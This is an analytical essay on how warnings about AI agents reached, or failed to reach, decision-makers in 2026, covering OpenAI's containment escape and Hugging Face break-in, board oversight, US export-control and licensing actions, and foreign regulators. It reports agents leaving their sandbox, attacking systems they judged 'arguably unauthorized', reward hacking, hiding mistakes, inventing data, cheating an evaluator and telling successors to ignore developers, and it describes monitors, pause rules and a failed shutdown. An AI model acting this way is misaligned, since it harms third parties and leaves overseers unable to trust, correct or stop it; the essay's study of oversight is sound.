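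OpenAI admits the failure in two accounts published the same day, but words it differently in each. According to Axios, the technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account uses "should" instead of "could", which is a franker admission, but its timeline omits the alert of 27 June. A director who read only that version would not learn that staff had considered stopping the test and decided against it.

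The on-call staff may have had an understandable reason, since the agents were taking a hacking test, which is supposed to produce suspicious activity. But the location of the activity should have worried them, because the agents had moved beyond the environment meant to contain them. Someone who knew about the unauthorised internet access in May would have recognised that more easily.

The agents' written reasoning also contained warnings, but nobody was reading it. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. OpenAI used automated monitors to read such reasoning during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. When it later ran the monitors on old records, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

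OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would probably have been enough warning. But a team of its employees saw the activity in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Better monitors are a sensible remedy, but the company would not have needed them if it had used what those employees saw.

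The first outside assessment by a public body came on 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the obvious lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a lab cannot count on the next warning being as visible as the messages of May. The panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is.

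Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it was assessing. These ties are a reason to read the panel's judgements with care. They matter less for the dates, which come from OpenAI, because the company had no reason to make them look worse than they were.

Nobody outside OpenAI has fully explained why the warnings of May and June went no further. The company engaged METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the models' behaviour. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR agreed to answer a specific set of questions, a much narrower task than investigating root causes. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its own practices had shaped its response.

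### The pauses, and a rule that changes the default

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that it says played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its safety policy committed it to pause development. So the pause is partly evidence that a test result can reach the company's leaders and trigger a rule written in advance.

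OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This small change may be the most useful of those made in August, because it suits a situation that nobody yet understands. Had it applied in June, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

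Under this rule, if one severe alert in 20 is real and staff can't explain any of them in time, the lab will stop work for 19 false alarms for every real problem it catches. If each stop wastes $100,000 of computing, the false alarms will cost $1.9 million, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford. The greater danger is that tired staff who have seen 19 false alarms will dismiss the next alert too quickly.

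On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data or uploaded files to public websites without asking. One unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. Some of the incidents were minor, but models that hide their mistakes make it harder for their supervisors to know when to worry.

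More cases followed within days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two cases involving the US government. Agents had accessed Census Bureau data and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had also tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm that report, and the department found no sign of damage. In June, an agent had got past the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, but the authorities did not hear of it until September.

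OpenAI's new disclosure procedure may not shorten a delay like that one. Any employee can now flag an incident, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations go on a slower track, and these include most of the incidents outsiders have the strongest interest in hearing about. Some delay is reasonable if publishing early would expose an unrepaired weakness to attackers, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the affected organisation.

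On 20 September, a research model got limited access to the internet from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about two hours too long.

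OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that during the pause the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House, when it had good reason to look careful. Even so, the process worked as it is supposed to, because researchers objected and OpenAI did not go ahead with the release.

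In November OpenAI described a fuller set of changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass one review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

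The automatic pause matters more than the 35 seconds. In the summer, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the order to stop, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. An automatic pause could have stopped the agents in May, because it does not require anyone to understand what is happening. But it works only for events that someone has thought to list, such as a connection to the internet. Stopping a new kind of misbehaviour would still depend on an employee noticing something odd and persuading a colleague to take it seriously.

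The safety documentation that OpenAI wants to require during training may help in such cases, because somebody would have to explain in writing why it is safe to continue. OpenAI says it is still working towards the full version, the "safety case" used in aviation and nuclear power.

### The incidents nobody had noticed at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic found four break-ins in its evaluation transcripts. These came about differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Claude models had reached the internet from an evaluation environment run by another company.

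In this case nobody had seen the incidents, so no engineer's warning had been ignored. There were four in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. For an even chance, they would have had to read about 22,000. Realistically, only an automated search could have found the incidents, and someone had to decide what to search for before running it.

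Anthropic got the idea for its search from OpenAI's disclosure. According to Axios, Meta also reported in the weeks after the attack that its models had broken into real systems during testing. These cases support the UN panel's observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. OpenAI's disclosure probably did more to inform Anthropic's leaders about their own models than any internal report they had received that summer. Anthropic deserves credit for running the search and publishing the result, although it could have done so before July.

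Testing companies can pass on warnings too. OpenAI described a separate case in which a model being tested by the security company Irregular broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet. It paused the evaluations, investigated and told OpenAI. An outside tester has less to lose than the lab if a flagship model looks bad, but it still needs the lab's business and may be slow to report its own mistakes.

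### What OpenAI's directors knew before November 2023

In the 2026 incidents, information stalled among staff. The earlier dispute at OpenAI was about what the chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board, whose members later gave conflicting accounts.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, she said, two executives described their own experiences with him to the board and supplied screenshots and documents.

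Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, gives a more specific example. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of the model in India without the panel's approval. A director found out when an employee mentioned it after a board meeting.

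Further evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, which went to trial in 2026. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's three outside directors while he was its chief scientist and a director himself. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

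Sutskever also acknowledged that most of the screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

Altman and the later board dispute that he hid dangers. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model that had been available to developers for months, and few people there expected it to be a sensation. The company said Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no financial interest in it. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the company. It concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited that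 finding in reply to Toner. Altman conceded that he could have handled a disagreement with one director with more grace and care.

Both sides may be partly right. The launch of ChatGPT is a weak example of a suppressed safety warning, because the underlying model was already in use. The story about the three features is more serious if Hagey's account is correct, since directors who are told that a safety check was done will usually stop asking about it. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't tell how the investigators weighed such episodes.

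The way information reached the board served neither the directors nor Altman well. The directors depended on executives who were afraid to speak openly and who waited until they had a case for dismissal. Altman had no chance to answer the memo before the vote. If the board had regularly spoken to staff, with Altman's knowledge, it could have checked a disputed safety claim when it first came up in late 2022.

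### What boards and trustees receive now

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is the last to receive warnings, after management and the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as an internal group of company leaders. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. This prevents the company from telling its directors something and leaving him out. It helps less when the directors have not been told either. That could easily have happened in June 2026, when the matter had not even reached the leaders of the security response.

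OpenAI has given employees a way to appeal their managers' decisions, at least on disclosure. In September it said that anyone who was overruled could take the matter to senior leadership, and by November such disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group. As OpenAI describes them, both routes end with people who work for the chief executive. An employee who thinks the chief executive is the problem would need a way to reach Kolter's committee directly.

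Anthropic must notify its trustees before it takes certain major actions, so that they have time to object. A briefing or risk report after the event comes too late for that. But the duty covers only actions that management knows it is about to take. Anthropic did not know about its models' break-ins until the search, so it could not have notified the trustees of them earlier.

Directors and trustees therefore see mostly finished conclusions, while the most valuable early warnings are usually unfinished. They can't read every alert, and if they tried, they would end up doing the staff's job badly. But they could ask each month for a count of the serious alerts that staff decided not to act on, with the reasons for a few chosen at random. A director who had seen such a report in early July might have asked about the alert of 27 June. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting the decisions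 that changed after somebody challenged them. If that count stays at zero for a year, the challenges are probably having no effect.

### The evening before Challenger

Organisations that know their technology far better than any AI lab knows its models have also failed to pass warnings up to the people who decide. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work properly in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius).

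NASA managers on the call challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

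Part of the trouble was the way the engineers presented their data. The discussion centred on flights that had come back with damaged O-rings, and these included warm launches as well as cold ones, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that 4 of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer (19 per cent) had shown damage, compared with all 3 of the colder launches. NASA and Thiokol already had these numbers, but nobody had put them together for the people deciding.

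At OpenAI, too, people in different parts of the organisation held pieces of information that would have been alarming together, and the leaders decided to restart without that information. But the Thiokol engineers knew what they were afraid of and said so, while OpenAI's staff in May apparently did not grasp what they had seen. Protecting employees who object, as Toyota does by letting any worker stop the production line without punishment, would have been a good remedy at Thiokol. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where odd observations first needed to reach someone who could interpret them.

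A shuttle launch also has a fixed moment for raising objections. The launch director asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch were not among those asked, but NASA could have included them. OpenAI's agents did their damage in the middle of a test that ran for days, so there was no launch to hold. A lab needs stopping rules that apply throughout a test like that. The UN panel reports that the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, whereas a rubber seal does not conceal its damage.

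The presidential commission questioned witnesses under oath and in public, including the engineers whose advice the managers had rejected. By contrast, outsiders know about the decision of 27 June only from OpenAI, which has not named the people who made it or published their reasoning.

### Whether finding and pausing shows that the system works

Defenders of the labs can point out that OpenAI found the problem, told the public two days after the July alert and published a detailed account that made it look bad. The company also stopped expensive training runs, and its researchers later persuaded it to delay a model. Companies that report honestly will appear to have more accidents than companies that keep quiet. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and regulators treated reported mistakes as useful information. Critics who use every disclosure as proof of incompetence will discourage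 the labs from disclosing problems.

This is a good argument for leniency toward companies that report their own mistakes, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened in July. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert, which concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network after the agents had returned there. If they had not returned, OpenAI might have learned of the attack later, perhaps from the victim.

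Labs can also disclose only the incidents they have found. OpenAI took 11 months to disclose the earliest of its September cases, and Anthropic did not know about its own until it searched. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state says were at least 80 incidents of agents escaping their test environments. Nobody can say what fraction of all incidents these cases represent.

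OpenAI does seem to be responding faster. In the summer, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests, while in September the whole episode took less than three hours. The two events were different in kind and the second was much easier to recognise, but the company had clearly improved its monitoring in between. But its shutdown mechanism then failed the first time it was publicly known to have been needed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than the company expected and that it also had its own things to fix.

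The UN panel is not much reassured when agents are successfully stopped, because more capable agents may be better at hiding. OpenAI could catch these agents partly because they left a long written record of their actions. A lab that relies on finding problems afterwards also needs the damage to be small enough to repair, as it mostly was in July.

Drills would provide better evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and want an independent observer present when a lab tests it. The observer could plant a harmless sign of trouble in a training run without telling anyone on duty, then time how long the warning takes to reach someone who can halt the run and how long the run then takes to stop. A drill in early September might have found the broken shutdown before OpenAI needed it.

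## Whether governments can overrule the companies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by the end of the day no customer could use either. So a government can quickly overrule a lab. It is harder to tell whether the officials understood what they were ruling on, or what would stop them from using that power badly.

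### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed national security agencies to build classified tests of how well a model can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public gets access after the partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

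Trump had hesitated even over this voluntary order. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. An analysis at the legal site Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried. The order invoked no such statute, but the Commerce Department had one it could use.

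### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the June letter an unprecedented use of that power. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

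The department can issue such a letter without public notice, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but its product would be off the market while it did so. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that disobeying the order could have brought criminal penalties.

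The department ended the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and customers had the models back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed something dangerous or officials had misjudged the model.

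The withdrawal is the best evidence that someone is in control, at least once a model is on sale. But the government acted only after the release, and its order restricted who could receive the models, so Anthropic's American staff could carry on training the next one. The order worked partly because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, so a much longer suspension would have started to lose its purpose.

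### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news", since OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company complied but objected to making such vetting permanent (RANE, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

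No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Conner argues this at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The executive order supplied a procedure, and the letter to Anthropic showed the other labs what might happen if they declined to follow one. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

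People with different politics concluded that the US now in effect licenses AI models. The journalist Lee (2026) did so in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, three days after the GPT-5.6 announcement. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime as soon as Trump signed it.

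Two cases in one month are limited evidence, and both delays lasted less than three weeks. But the labs are worse off in one respect than companies that need an ordinary licence, because those companies can read the rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it, and five senators wrote to demand answers. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

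Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The conservative James Madison Institute similarly worries that an official who can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions from it. These arguments support the complaint that too few people decide, because a handful of officials has only joined a handful of executives. Voters can remove a president, but they can't judge decisions that he keeps secret. Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional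 override.

### What the courts have allowed

Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won one ruling in their longer fight. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 but prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted all AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and that in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

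Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and did not think the company's products posed a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop Claude performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain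 risk*).

Katsas identified a real problem, since a customer that distrusts a developer cannot confirm that the developer's model will carry out every lawful instruction. But that is true of every lab's models. Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused certain uses, and a lab that kept the same objections private would have looked safer.

Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon did not get the product it had asked for. The appeals court let the department stop using Claude and keep contractors from using it on defence work, a much narrower power than deciding what Anthropic may build or sell to anyone else. The courts were also slow. The appeals court ruled more than three weeks after the Pentagon's 2 September deadline for removing Claude. If a company's model is off the market for only 18 days, it can expect little help from a court process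 that takes six months.

Judges might protect publication more strongly. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and officials must still meet a very demanding standard to block speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing scheme. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The law may therefore be weakest for open-weight releases, even though mistakes there would be the hardest to reverse.

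### A promise with dates

Four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic, along with Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until then nobody can enforce it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out.

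*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each company should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

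Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step. A standard that companies help to write can appear much sooner than a statute. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised, some of what it contains. Each company will hire its own auditor, and at Meta and SpaceX the committee will consist of directors whom the chief executive has the votes to replace. On the day of the signing Trump promised never to stifle the technology, although his administration had pulled two models from the market in June. The accord is more consistent than the June events with the view that nobody is in control, because it gives no one the power to stop a release.

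The Federal Trade Commission could give such promises some legal force. It can sue a company that deceives consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A lab that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed subpoenaing both companies and was reportedly seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic expected possible changes to how it designs its models.

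The commission can use subpoenas to get evidence that no voluntary scheme would, perhaps including the reasoning behind OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue. But it investigates after the event, and it is looking for harm to consumers, which is only part of what could go wrong. The inquiry also isn't clearly independent of the accord, because Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the commission's chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies.

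### Blocking powers in Europe and China

The EU and China have both written down powers that the American government has had to improvise.

| Government | What officials can order | What they can't easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A licence for foreign access; removal from the government's own systems | Weights already published; training by American staff |
| European Union | Documents, tests and safeguards; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Models that a lab doesn't offer in the EU |
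| China | A security assessment before launch; correction or suspension of a service | Models that a lab doesn't offer to the Chinese public; weights already published |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk across the EU, it can order a recall. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days of sales, but for a lab whose revenue had quadrupled since the previous year, it would be less than three days of current sales. A recall order is therefore a much greater threat than a fine.

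The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026, so the Commission did not have them in the spring, when Anthropic kept it waiting for access to Mythos Preview. They might not have helped, because a recall is no threat to a company that has chosen not to sell a model in Europe, and keeping a model out of Europe doesn't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European bank. Even a national regulator can be effective when a company wants European customers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks.

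China's 2023 rules cover generative AI offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output and correct the model, for example by retraining it. Few people doubt that the state would prevail in a dispute. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin.

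A government can have power over a company without knowing much about its models, however. Under a technical standard that Chinese authorities issued in 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must pass. Most of the risks the standard lists concern forbidden content, discrimination and similar harms, so a model could pass easily and still be able to break into a power company's network. The rules also exempt models that a lab develops but doesn't offer to the public. China's system addresses the fear that no one can control private companies, but it also gives the state the concentrated power that Hadshar worries about.

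### What government testers can see

Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models after the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither was founded with a legal right to enter a lab, so they test what companies agree to show them.

Government testers can understand parts of these systems well enough to find problems their makers missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider could combine them with another kind of attack to take control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had also given the British institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and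 the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse.

Officials see much less of what happens before a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during training and internal testing, when officials had no reason to look. OpenAI's staff took nearly eight weeks to understand what the agents were doing, almost twice the 30 days available to officials under the executive order. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that would help someone build a biological weapon could score below the threshold. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate, and more visibility into models that labs use internally.

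The government testers depend on the labs for staff as well as access. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Governments would struggle to find this expertise elsewhere, and someone who has built a model knows where to look for faults. But a tester may go easy on a future employer. Money also limits the testers. Britain launched its testing programme in 2023 with £100 million, roughly what Anthropic paid for short-term compute every two or three days this summer.

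A few dozen good testers can keep up with four or five labs, but probably not with forty, which gives some support to those who favour having few frontier labs. The testers still need access, though, and so far they have relied on the companies to grant it voluntarily.

### Influence in the other direction

Labs also shape the rules that governments apply to them. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners got it, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Lobbying may have shortened the period, though Trump had doubts of his own.

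In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording for this was "not precise enough".

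Going to court would protect labs from arbitrary officials, as Conner wants. But the government would have to prove its case with evidence held mostly by the company, and do so in time to prevent a catastrophe it had called imminent. If officials had only a suspicion in June, they could hardly have met that standard. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly proposed letting the government block dangerous training or releases. The amount of proof required in the next draft will determine whether that is a real change.

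AI companies, their executives and their investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour more regulation. The industry is divided over regulation, but a candidate who accepts help from either side depends on money from people who run AI companies or invest in them.

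Governments also buy from the companies they regulate. When the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, it could turn to another lab, and Conner notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against its rival. Even so, the department gave itself six months to remove Claude. In June 2025, when Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to carry its astronauts to the space station. He took it back within hours, and Trump did not cancel the contracts. A government with several interchangeable suppliers can punish one and buy from another. If a single lab pulled far ahead, or the labs merged into one project, officials would have fewer companies to deal with but no alternative supplier.

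## Whether the public notices

Voters can remove officials who misuse their power over AI, and customers can leave a lab they distrust, but both need to know there is something to object to and have a way to make their objections effective. Americans followed AI closely in 2026, and this had the clearest effects where companies wanted to build near their homes. They could see much less of the models that labs were using internally.

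### What the labs have and have not released

By the time a lab releases a model, its staff may have been using it for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI also kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published its description of the model on 7 April (*Claude Mythos Preview*). Most people still could not use the model at that point.

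Buck, who writes for Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months from now, and asked how many months ahead it would have to show to be as useful as a job at a leading lab. He guessed 2.5, and the lab employees he asked gave similar answers. He thought the gap was small because competition pushed labs to release models quickly. But he is a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip, so the gap must be larger for an ordinary voter.

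He also expected the delay to grow if one lab pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its research, because that lab would be under less pressure to release anything. Even a delay of the same length would hide more progress. If research ran six times as fast, 2.5 months would contain as much progress as 15 months do now.

By November something like this seemed to be happening. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones and are struggling to establish that the new models are safe enough to release. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

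These accounts are anonymous and don't quantify "far stronger", but the published results support them. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. According to IT之家, a mathematician at Anthropic found the line of proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. Anyone who follows the news could learn that the lab had a remarkable model, but not what else it could do.

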